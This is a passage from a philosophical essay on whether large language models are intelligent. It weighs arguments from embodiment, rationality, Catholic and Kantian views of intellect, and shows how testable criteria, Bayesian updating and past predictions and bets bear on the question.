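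If a body matters because it provides feedback, some current systems get feedback without one. Coding agents respond to error messages, and a model that works out an unfamiliar game learns from the results of its own moves. The model's parameters stay the same, though, so the experience doesn't change it permanently the way burning a hand changes a child. Engineers might be able to remove this difference without building a body.

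If a body matters for development or for having something at stake, LLMs do lack what a living body provides. Animals and paralysed people have it, so the requirement excludes neither. But its proponents still need to argue that intelligence itself depends on it. Having something at stake explains why an animal tries to get things right, and a physical childhood explains how people come to understand their surroundings. Neither explanation rules out a system that gets things right for other reasons or learns in another way. Most of the researchers Højer and colleagues surveyed didn't consider a body relevant to intelligence.

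### Responding to reasons

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue that thinkers are by their nature rational and that ChatGPT could not be. Their conclusion concerns thinking, so it counts against intelligence only if nothing can be intelligent without thinking. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, set out the argument like this:

1. If LLMs think, they are rational.
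2. If LLMs think, they are not rational.
3. So LLMs do not think.

The premises don't contradict each other. If supposing that LLMs think leads to two incompatible results, the supposition must be false. Here a thinker is rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if its starting beliefs entail or support its conclusion. For example, the belief that it rained last night supports the belief that the ground is wet.

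The second premise relies on a claim about what an LLM can reason from. Suppose an LLM concludes that Paris is in France. According to Stoljar and Zhang, its starting beliefs could only be about patterns in text, such as that "France" often follows "Paris is in". They don't think this fact about words supports a conclusion about a city. If the LLM's conclusions were also about words, its inferences might be correct, but it would be reasoning about tokens at best.

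This premise is open to doubt. Patterns in text can be good evidence about the world. If thousands of independent atlases and train timetables place Paris in France, it probably is there, and most people who have never visited know it from similar evidence. The interventions on networks also suggest that some LLMs internally represent more than words, such as the US state that contains Dallas. And even a system that reasoned correctly about tokens would be reasoning about something.

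Gottlieb and his co-authors attack the first premise instead. Stoljar and Zhang accept that thinkers are sometimes irrational, since psychologists have documented many systematic errors in human reasoning. But they ask us to imagine a supposed thinker that never responds correctly to its evidence, and say it would be better to conclude that it isn't a thinker. Gottlieb and colleagues answer that an irrational being still makes inferences, though bad ones, and that making inferences is thinking. A maths teacher who finds a faulty step in a pupil's homework, for example, still takes the pupil to have made an inference.

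They argue that this holds on very different theories of inference. On one theory, people infer when they take their premises to support a conclusion, and they can be wrong about that support. On another, inference means following formal rules built into the mind, and a mind could contain a bad rule, such as "if it rained, the ground is wet; the ground is wet; so it rained". The philosopher Cameron Buckner has a less demanding theory that includes animals. He describes lions that have learned to attack giraffes stuck in a sandy riverbed, where the giraffes can't kick. If a storm leaves the sand slightly too thin, a lioness may misjudge the situation and get kicked, but she has still made a judgement.

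The pupil is not a very convincing example. We recognise the mistake as reasoning partly because the pupil often reasons well, whereas Stoljar and Zhang were asking about a being that never does. The bad rule is a better reply, because a mind could contain only bad rules and apply them consistently, and it would be odd to say that such a mind wasn't thinking.

Gottlieb and his co-authors think that if LLMs think at all, they probably do so by association alone, without making inferences, even bad ones. In association, one idea brings up another, as when someone goes from "unscrupulous" to "lawyer". Arguments don't undo associations. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Nordic dish of dried fish, may feel sick at the smell for years, even after learning that the piece they ate had been poisoned.

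Psychologists can weaken an association in other ways. In extinction, one thing repeatedly appears without the other, as when a dog hears a bell without getting food and eventually stops salivating. In counterconditioning, something acquires the opposite value, as when an electric collar makes leaving the yard unpleasant. Gottlieb and his co-authors turn this into a test. If only these two procedures can directly change a mental step, and reasons can't, the step is probably associative. They then go through the ways in which people change what an LLM does:

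| Method | Example | Their classification |
|---|---|---|
| More pre-training | A model that follows "sleep" with "furiously" trains on Wikipedia and switches to "peacefully" | Extinction |
| Human feedback | Low ratings stop a model from answering "that's a stupid question" | Counterconditioning |
| Changing the temperature, a setting for how randomly the software picks tokens | Answers to "Where is Paris?" become more varied | Indirect, like putting electrodes in a brain |
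| Chatting | A user tells the model that Baltimore is not in Texas | Neither conditioning nor rational persuasion |

Chatting is the difficult case. If a prompt pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, and asks what goes with 4, a model can answer 9. Gottlieb and his co-authors accept that this looks like learning, and not much like learning by association. But they argue that a reason can move someone only if that person believes it. An LLM's beliefs, if it has any, would be in its parameters, which don't change during a chat, so the model can't come to believe what the user tells it. They also consider whether a prompt might work by redirecting the model's attention, but reply that attention is open to rational criticism only when an inference controls it, and whether LLMs make inferences is itself in dispute.

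The argument is weak where it infers from an LLM's fixed parameters that it can't form new beliefs. Gottlieb and his co-authors themselves count passing judgements as thoughts, alongside lasting beliefs. If a colleague tells me that today's meeting has moved to room 12, I can go there for that reason and forget it by evening. A prompt might produce a similarly temporary state in an LLM's activations, like the Texas features that led Claude 3.5 Haiku to its answer. The lutefisk-eater's nausea, by contrast, doesn't respond to new information.

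Their test also counts too much as association. The small network that learned clock addition changed only through training, which they would count as conditioning, yet it learned a general rule for adding. Similarly, a pupil rewarded with gold stars may learn to do algebra. How people change a mental step can therefore be a poor guide to what kind of step it is.

Even if their conclusion is right, it need not count against intelligence. They say that calling LLMs associative thinkers doesn't demote the models, and they distinguish what a system can do from what it infers. Human vision has to work out distances from ambiguous images, but the person who sees a tree doesn't infer where it is. An LLM might similarly solve problems across many domains without making inferences of its own. Anyone who requires inference for intelligence also has to choose a theory of inference. Buckner's theory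 counts lions as capable of inference, while a theory that required careful reflection on premises would exclude infants and most animals.

### Intellect and the judging of ends

Some writers, including the Catholic philosopher Edward Feser, openly defend the view that human intelligence differs in kind from anything a computer has. In a Catholic World Report essay, Feser objects that Chen and his co-authors define general intelligence by what it enables people to do. He compares this to defining gold as a yellowish metal, a definition that pyrite also satisfies. He argues that a good definition gives a thing's essence, from which its other typical features follow. Water, for example, is clear and liquid at room temperature because it is H₂O. Similarly, he thinks intelligence enables people to do mathematics and science but does not consist of those abilities.

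His positive argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another.
2. Doing any of this requires grasping meanings.
3. Computers respond only to the physical form of symbols and never to their meanings.
4. So computers only simulate intelligence, however well they perform.

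Feser compares AI with stage magic. Better tricks make a more convincing illusion, but we know they aren't real magic because we know the performers use sleight of hand. He therefore rejects the idea that intelligence and simulation are rival explanations of the evidence. In his view, we know from how computers work, before any test, that they only simulate intelligence.

Feser's definition of intelligence is reasonable and doesn't mention humans. He allows that intelligence can look different from ours. His definition also covers infants and people with brain damage, because he thinks something can block the abilities that normally flow from intelligence without removing the intelligence itself. A critic has to reject the third premise, or argue that a system can grasp meanings by responding to physical forms in a sufficiently complex way. Neurons also respond only to physical signals, though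 Feser can answer that neurons alone don't explain human thought, a view he defends in *Immortal Souls*. Sleight of hand can't be magic because magic, by definition, isn't an ordinary physical process. Materialists and Feser disagree about whether intelligence can be such a process, so the comparison with magic depends on that dispute.

The Vatican draws a similar distinction in *Antiqua et Nova*, using two terms from Aquinas. *Ratio* is reasoning step by step towards a judgement, and *intellectus* is the direct grasp of a truth, which reasoning presupposes. For example, reasoning through a proof requires seeing that each step follows from the one before. Both belong to a single intelligence, which is a faculty of the whole person, who has a body, emotions, relationships and a desire for truth. The Vatican argues that people who call AI intelligent mean only that it performs tasks associated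 with the human mind, regardless of how it does so.

Part of this disagreement is verbal. The Vatican accepts that AI systems can adapt to new situations and suggest solutions their programmers didn't foresee, which is much of what functional intelligence requires, but it denies that this amounts to thinking. A critic could reply that seeing that a proof works consists only of checking and correcting it, or that an LLM could have whatever else is involved. The Vatican includes every human being in its account of intelligence because it regards the capacity for understanding as part of human nature "whether exercised well or poorly". It excludes other animals on the grounds that only humans grasp the nature of things by abstraction. A critic who thinks that crows reason about causes might reply that they also abstract, even if only a little.

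In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), quoted in Santa Clara University's *Do You Think You Understand AI Consciousness?*, Pope Leo XIV grants that AI systems often surpass human intelligence in speed and computing capacity. But he holds that they "merely imitate certain functions of human intelligence". He says they have no experiences and no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and don't know "from within" what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. He also says they have no conscience, since they don't judge good and evil or bear responsibility for consequences. Leo concludes that they don't understand what they produce, because they lack the emotional, relational and spiritual perspective through which people grow in wisdom.

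Leo makes understanding depend on experience, so consciousness becomes relevant to intelligence. This is plausible for some subjects, such as grief, which someone who has never lost a friend may discuss sensibly while still missing something important. It is much less plausible for mathematics, since nobody needs to have felt joy or pain to understand why there is no largest prime number. A critic can therefore accept Leo's premise for wisdom but reject it for intelligence in general. A critic could also question his claim that AI systems have no experiences, and Santa Clara University reports complaints that the encyclical doesn't engage with opposing arguments.

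Theologians disagree about how AI differs from humans. Luis O. Jiménez-Rodríguez compares intelligence, agency and creativity in AI with what these words mean in the doctrine that God made humans in his image. He concludes that AI is a *figura hominis*, a figure of the human being, and not merely an instrument.

The philosopher Sasha Mudd defends a requirement that doesn't depend on religion. Her essay in the magazine *Aeon*, quoted by Science and Culture Today, opens with a computer scientist telling an audience that LLMs are intelligent because they optimise and get better at it with experience. Mudd connects this argument to David Hume's 1739 claim that reason is only "the slave of the passions", meaning that our desires set our goals and reason finds the means. She prefers Immanuel Kant's richer idea, in which reason also lets us ask whether a goal is worth pursuing, whether we can justify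 it, and whether pursuing it would treat other people as mere tools.

Mudd links this to freedom. She says a mechanical being is pushed forward by earlier states, such as desires and biological drives, while a rational being can imagine a future, such as a friendship repaired or an injustice put right, and act to bring it about. If intelligence were only optimisation, she warns, the future would belong to whatever achieves its goals most efficiently. Legg and Hutter's measure illustrates her worry, since an agent gains nothing on it by asking whether its reward is worth having.

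One objection to Mudd's argument is that judging goals belongs to wisdom or morality rather than intelligence. A brilliant fraudster who never questions his greed still seems intelligent. Mudd herself writes about reason, and Science and Culture Today equates reason with intelligence for the sake of discussion. A Kantian could answer that the fraudster is intelligent because he could question his greed, even if he never does. Most animals can't do this, as far as we know, and neither can infants yet. Requiring this ability would therefore deny intelligence to crows and octopuses, a conclusion many biologists would find unacceptable.

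Another response is that a mechanical being could set its own goals. Human brains also follow physical laws, and many philosophers think that a person whose actions have physical causes can still act for good reasons. If so, being a machine doesn't prevent an LLM from doing the same, though it might still lack the ability. LLMs can write objections to a plan and propose a better one, but they might only be repeating opinions that their training favoured. To test this, researchers could give a model a goal and then add facts that bear on whether the goal is worth pursuing. If the model's verdict changed with the relevant facts, even in unfamiliar cases, but not with flattery or rewording, it would be doing at least part of what Mudd means by reason.

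## What would count as evidence for or against

People who deny that LLMs are intelligent, like people who affirm it, should be able to say what would change their minds. Gilestro asks sceptics to imagine that LLMs keep improving as they have over the past five years, until they match human experts at unfamiliar tasks and can predict how accurate their own answers are. In this scenario, researchers also find increasingly sophisticated representations inside the models. He asks at what point a sceptic would concede that this is no longer mimicry.

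### Criteria fixed in advance

Gilestro accepts an answer only if it meets three conditions:

- The criterion is a test that someone could run, with a measurable result. "Genuine understanding" doesn't qualify unless the sceptic also explains how to detect it.
- The same criterion would count for humans and animals. If a person or a crow met it, the sceptic would accept that as evidence of intelligence.
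- The sceptic states it before the results come in and changes their verdict if a system meets it.

A bet by the economist Bryan Caplan shows what such a commitment looks like. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics exam, he bet $500 in *AI Bet!* that no AI would get an A on at least five of his six most recent midterm exams by January 2029. The AI gets one attempt at each exam. Caplan promised to grade it on the same scale as his students and to let another economist rule on any complaint about the marking. Anyone who wanted to use the bet as a criterion for intelligence would have to explain why those exams measure intelligence.

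Quattrociocchi and colleagues also offer criteria, which are robustness across environments, reliable generalisation to new situations and goal-directed behaviour without human direction. These are reasonable, but they have no numerical thresholds, so a critic could call almost any system insufficiently robust.

A commenter on Daily Nous made a smaller claim that is easier to check. Philosophy professors can say roughly where they know less, and the commenter bet that their doubts would match their errors, whereas an LLM's errors are "completely unpredictable". Researchers can test this by asking for a confidence level with each answer. A well-calibrated system is right on about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Gilestro cites a 2022 study in which Kadavath and colleagues found that LLMs predicted their own accuracy reasonably well, and that larger models did better. The commenter's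 claim is therefore too strong, although LLMs' overconfident ratings of news sources show that calibration can fail on particular tasks.

Supporters of LLM intelligence should also say what would count against their view. In a passage quoted on Daily Nous, Chen and his co-authors write that "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates". If so, failures accumulate too, and Chen and his co-authors should say how many would make them withdraw their claim. They argue that invented facts don't disqualify LLMs because people also have false memories and assert them confidently. That may be right at the rates they have in mind, but they don't say how often an LLM would have to invent facts to be disqualified.

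Gilestro suggests asking which failures would justify lowering our estimate of a system's intelligence, but he doesn't list any. He does say that the sceptics would have been vindicated if networks had contained only circuits for memorised material. He wrote this after researchers had found more than that, so it doesn't meet his own third condition. Supporters can also weaken their criteria after seeing the results. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse them of doing this with "artificial general intelligence", which used to mean flexible competence in new environments and which some people now use for high benchmark scores.

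### When no result could matter

Some sceptics think that LLMs lack a property $E$ whose absence would never show up in their behaviour ($B$) or mechanisms ($M$), the kind of property that Gilestro compares to phlogiston. For a functionally intelligent system ($I$), Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(E \mid B, M, I) = P(E \mid I)\,\frac{P(B, M \mid E, I)}{P(B, M \mid I)} = P(E \mid I)$$

The fraction equals 1, so no possible experiment can count for or against the claim that a functionally intelligent system has $E$. A sceptic who starts out 5% confident in the claim will still be 5% confident afterwards, and the same holds for someone who starts at 95%.

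Maudlin's remarks on Daily Nous suggest a reply. He says that Block's look-up table was "making a conceptual point", and such a point need not be an empirical hypothesis. To decide whether a machine that only retrieves finished replies is intelligent, we describe the machine and ask whether the word applies, rather than run an experiment. A property can also be real without affecting how a thing behaves. For example, a forged banknote that matches a genuine one atom for atom still isn't legal money, because the central bank didn't issue it.

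The reply is correct, but the sceptic then has to argue that intelligence is like money in this respect, and to answer the counterexample of the alien computer with the same parameters as an LLM. Applying a concept to a particular system may also require facts. For example, even if we accept the conceptual claim that a system that only retrieves replies isn't intelligent, whether LLMs only retrieve replies is an empirical question.

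A result can support a view only if the opposite result would have counted against it. Gary Marcus is one of the three critics who replied to Chen and his co-authors. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, the blogger Scott Alexander says Marcus thinks a GPT model that could answer every reasoning problem would still be something like a giant look-up table. That is an opponent's paraphrase, and Marcus may not accept it. But anyone who holds this view can't use an LLM's mistakes on reasoning problems as evidence for it.

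### What three hypotheses predict

Most testable claims about LLMs fall under one of three hypotheses: that an LLM retrieves stored material and matches local patterns, that it has a general ability to solve problems but uses methods unlike ours, or that it thinks much as people do.

| Evidence | Retrieval with local pattern matching | General problem solving by non-human means | Human-like cognition |
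|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to new tasks | Fails when a task stops resembling the training data | Succeeds in many domains, including some that people find hard, with gaps in odd places | Succeeds roughly where people do, and skill carries over to tasks people find similar |
| Altered problems | Accuracy falls with new names, numbers or wording | Accuracy holds if the structure stays the same, unless the change hits a known limit of the system | Accuracy holds except where the change also misleads people |
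| Learning from few examples | Picks out a familiar pattern but can't work out a new rule | Works out new rules, perhaps only after enormous earlier training | Works out new rules about as quickly as people with similar knowledge |
| Internal mechanisms | Stored passages and narrow rules | General procedures and world models, possibly unfamiliar ones | Representations and steps that match those in people |
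| Pattern of errors | Errors follow what is common in text | Errors follow the system's design, such as its tokens or limited input | The same slips and illusions as people, about as often |

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, made the kind of error we would expect from retrieval. According to Quanta Magazine (2023), it completed "A robin is not a…" with "robin" and "bird", words that often appear near "robin". GPT-4's trouble with ciphers whose answers were improbable sentences also fits retrieval. A new proof, or success at a game that comes without instructions, fits general problem solving much better than retrieval.

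The pattern of errors is most useful for distinguishing non-human problem solving from human-like cognition, because two systems with the same score can make different mistakes. Gilestro describes a 2024 study by Strachan and colleagues, who gave LLMs and 1,907 people a set of tests about what others think and intend. GPT-4 did as well as people or better at recognising false beliefs and indirect requests. It did worse at spotting social blunders, because it tended not to commit to an answer even when it had made the right inference. People usually miss blunders for other reasons.

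Supporters should state the system's limits before the test so that "non-human means" can't be used to excuse any strange failure. Nor does one of the three hypotheses have to explain everything a system does, since an LLM might retrieve the capital of France but work out a proof.

### A success and a failure in numbers

Gilestro proposes a Bayesian version of the imitation game in which evidence about mechanisms sets the starting credence and behaviour then raises or lowers it. This forces people to count both kinds of evidence openly, instead of bringing up mechanisms only when the behaviour is impressive.

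Suppose someone considers only two explanations for a model's success, retrieval and general problem solving, and gives general problem solving a credence of 0.10, or odds of 1 to 9. The model then solves an unpublished problem, which is six times as likely under general problem solving as under retrieval. The odds become 6 to 9, a credence of $6/15 = 0.40$.

Next, the model fails a reworded version of an easy problem. The probability of this failure is 0.2 if the model is a general problem solver and 0.7 if it relies on retrieval. The new credence is

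$$\frac{0.40 \times 0.2}{0.40 \times 0.2 + 0.60 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.08}{0.50} = 0.16$$

The failure removes most of the gain, and the final result would be the same if the failure had come first. Someone who started at 0.50 would rise to 0.86 and then fall to 0.63. The two people accept the same evidence and still disagree because their starting values differ. A person who starts at exactly 0 will stay at 0 whatever the evidence.

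People will also disagree about the ratio of six. If the problem resembles a published one, retrieval could have solved it too, and the ratio falls towards one.

It is tempting to multiply such ratios for every test a model passes, but this works only if the tests are independent under each hypothesis. The correct rule for two results $T_1$ and $T_2$ under a hypothesis $H$ is

$$P(T_1, T_2 \mid H) = P(T_1 \mid H)\,P(T_2 \mid T_1, H)$$

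Caplan's exams show why the second factor matters. *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* reports that GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the exam that had earned ChatGPT a D. Caplan wondered whether GPT-4 had been lucky or had seen the answers, so he tested it on his latest undergraduate exam. It scored 74 out of 90, another A (Caplan, 2023, *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*).

Suppose GPT-4 has a 0.90 probability of getting an A if it can reason about economics and 0.15 if it only matches familiar material, again a ratio of six. If the exams are treated as independent, two As multiply the odds that it can reason by 36 and raise a credence of 0.10 to 0.80. But the same professor wrote and graded both exams, so if his questions suit pattern matching on one, they probably do on the other. Suppose that, after one A, the probability of another is 0.95 for a reasoner and 0.90 for a pattern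 matcher. The second A then multiplies the odds by only 1.06, and the final credence is 0.41.

A different professor's exam is more informative. *GPT-4 Fails Economics* reports that GPT-4 scored 4 out of 90 on questions from final exams at the University of Rochester. The questions, course and grader all differed, so we can't tell which of them made the difference. Still, the result suggests that two As from one professor were weak evidence about performance on economics exams in general.

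### How earlier predictions turned out

Forecasts made before the results came in can test each side's ideas, but only if the forecasts are specific. PYMNTS's *Meta AI Head* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought LLMs would never reach human intelligence. No test can settle that forecast, because he named no task. He also wasn't relying on the statistical argument. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, he called it "quite possible that intelligence is just statistics" of a particular kind.

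In 2022, LeCun predicted that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object resting on it. He believed that no text explains this. GPT-4 easily answered such questions the following year. Both his prediction and his reason for it were wrong, since text evidently contains more about how objects move than he thought.

In March 2023, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in The New York Times that programs like ChatGPT might well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John refuses to talk to anyone, rather than that nobody can reason with him. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was working for OpenAI at the time, tried the sentence in *The False Promise of Chomskyism*, and ChatGPT seemed to read it correctly. This was an informal trial of one sentence. Pohl, writing for the University of California, reports a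 later and larger test, in which the linguist Gašper Beguš and his team asked several models to analyse and diagram 120 complex sentences. The team concluded that the most advanced models are beginning to reflect on how language is organised. Other linguists and cognitive scientists still disagree, including Murphy, Leivada and colleagues in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT* (2025).

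In January 2020, Marcus, one of that paper's authors, published a list of easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong. In *My Bet*, Alexander quotes one about putting two trophies on a table and adding another, where GPT-2's answer was five. Alexander complains that whenever a bigger model solves such problems, critics find slightly harder ones and say that these require true intelligence. Marcus replied in *Gaslighting and reality in AI* that many individual mistakes had gone but the underlying flaw, a lack of world models, remained. The later successes don't refute him by themselves, because listing current failures doesn't amount to predicting that they will last. His diagnosis has become harder to defend as a general claim, because researchers have since found world models in some networks, though others that predicted well had incoherent ones.

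Caplan forecast a C in 2023, a B three years later and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029, because he thought at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of their promises. GPT-4 got an A within three months. Caplan wrote that base rates had "clearly failed" him, but he didn't concede the bet and gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck.

Supporters of AI have often predicted progress much too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Turing expected machines to do well at the imitation game by about 2000, which was more than two decades too early. More recent forecasts of narrower abilities have been more accurate. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gave a 90% probability that by the end of March 2027 AI agents would succeed half the time at software tasks that take people at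 least eight hours. METR, an organisation that measures this, put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in early 2026, so the forecast came true roughly a year early.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines a bolder forecast that is still unresolved. Anthropic predicts a system that outperforms the most capable humans and works alone for days or weeks, with millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed.

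These cases aren't a random sample, because people remember the most embarrassing predictions. But sceptics who named a particular task that text-trained models couldn't do have tended to be proved wrong quickly, while forecasts that machines would soon be able to do any human task have a poor record. When models succeed at the tasks sceptics named, that is evidence against the reasons the sceptics gave, but it doesn't show that the bolder forecasts will come true.

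The most useful bet so far is still unresolved. In December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, listed ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Both men agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, so Marcus does let performance count. The 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

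Four of the tasks are at the limit of what the most gifted people can do. To win the bet, a system that did all the other tasks would still have to do two of these, which hardly any human could. The bet therefore fails Gilestro's second condition in one direction. A win would make it hard to deny that AI has general intelligence, but AI could lose and still have done as well as most people would.

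### A test both sides could accept

A fairer test would use a large set of unpublished tasks from many fields, written after the model's training ended. Each task would also have a reworded version and a version with an irrelevant detail added. Some tasks should have no answer that software can check, since developers can train models intensively on tasks that do. The organisers would have to keep every task away from the developers until the test was over.

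People would do the same tasks as the model, with the same instructions, practice examples, time and tools. Professionals would attempt the professional tasks and ordinary adults the ordinary ones. The judges shouldn't know whose work they are marking. In *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023), researchers copied ChatGPT's answers by hand onto an exam sheet, and graders marked it blind alongside the work of 200 students. ChatGPT narrowly passed, with 20.5 points out of 40. The researchers warned that similar questions and solutions were available online. Using unpublished tasks reduces this problem.

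Before the test, the developers would declare the model, its software and its budget. Marcus and Brundage suggest a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. That limit suits their question about what is technically feasible, but it is far too generous for a comparison with a person who has an afternoon to do the task. The organisers would also publish every attempt, because one success in a thousand tries is poor evidence of an ability.

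Finally, independent researchers would need access to the model's parameters and training data. In Communications of the ACM, Marcus complained that OpenAI had disclosed so little about GPT-4 that nobody could explain its successes or predict its failures. With access, researchers could search the training data for near copies of the tasks, trace how the model reached some of its answers, and test those traces by intervening in the model. In a partial precedent that Gilestro cites, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a Gemini-based agent on 700 of Erdős's open problems and examined its written reasoning for signs that it had reproduced someone else's solution. The agent found apparently new solutions to five.

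Before the test, both sides would write down which results would make them concede. A sceptic might agree to accept that the model can solve problems generally if it matched the median professional in eight fields out of ten, its score dropped no more than people's when the questions were reworded, and its training data contained no near copies of the questions. A supporter might agree to withdraw the claim if the model scored less than half what the professionals did in most fields, or if rewording lowered its score by 20 points more than theirs. They could argue about the numbers at this stage, when neither side knows whom a change would favour.

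Developers may refuse to open their models, and current methods can trace only some answers. Developers can also train on the tasks as soon as they are public, so each new generation of models would need new tasks.
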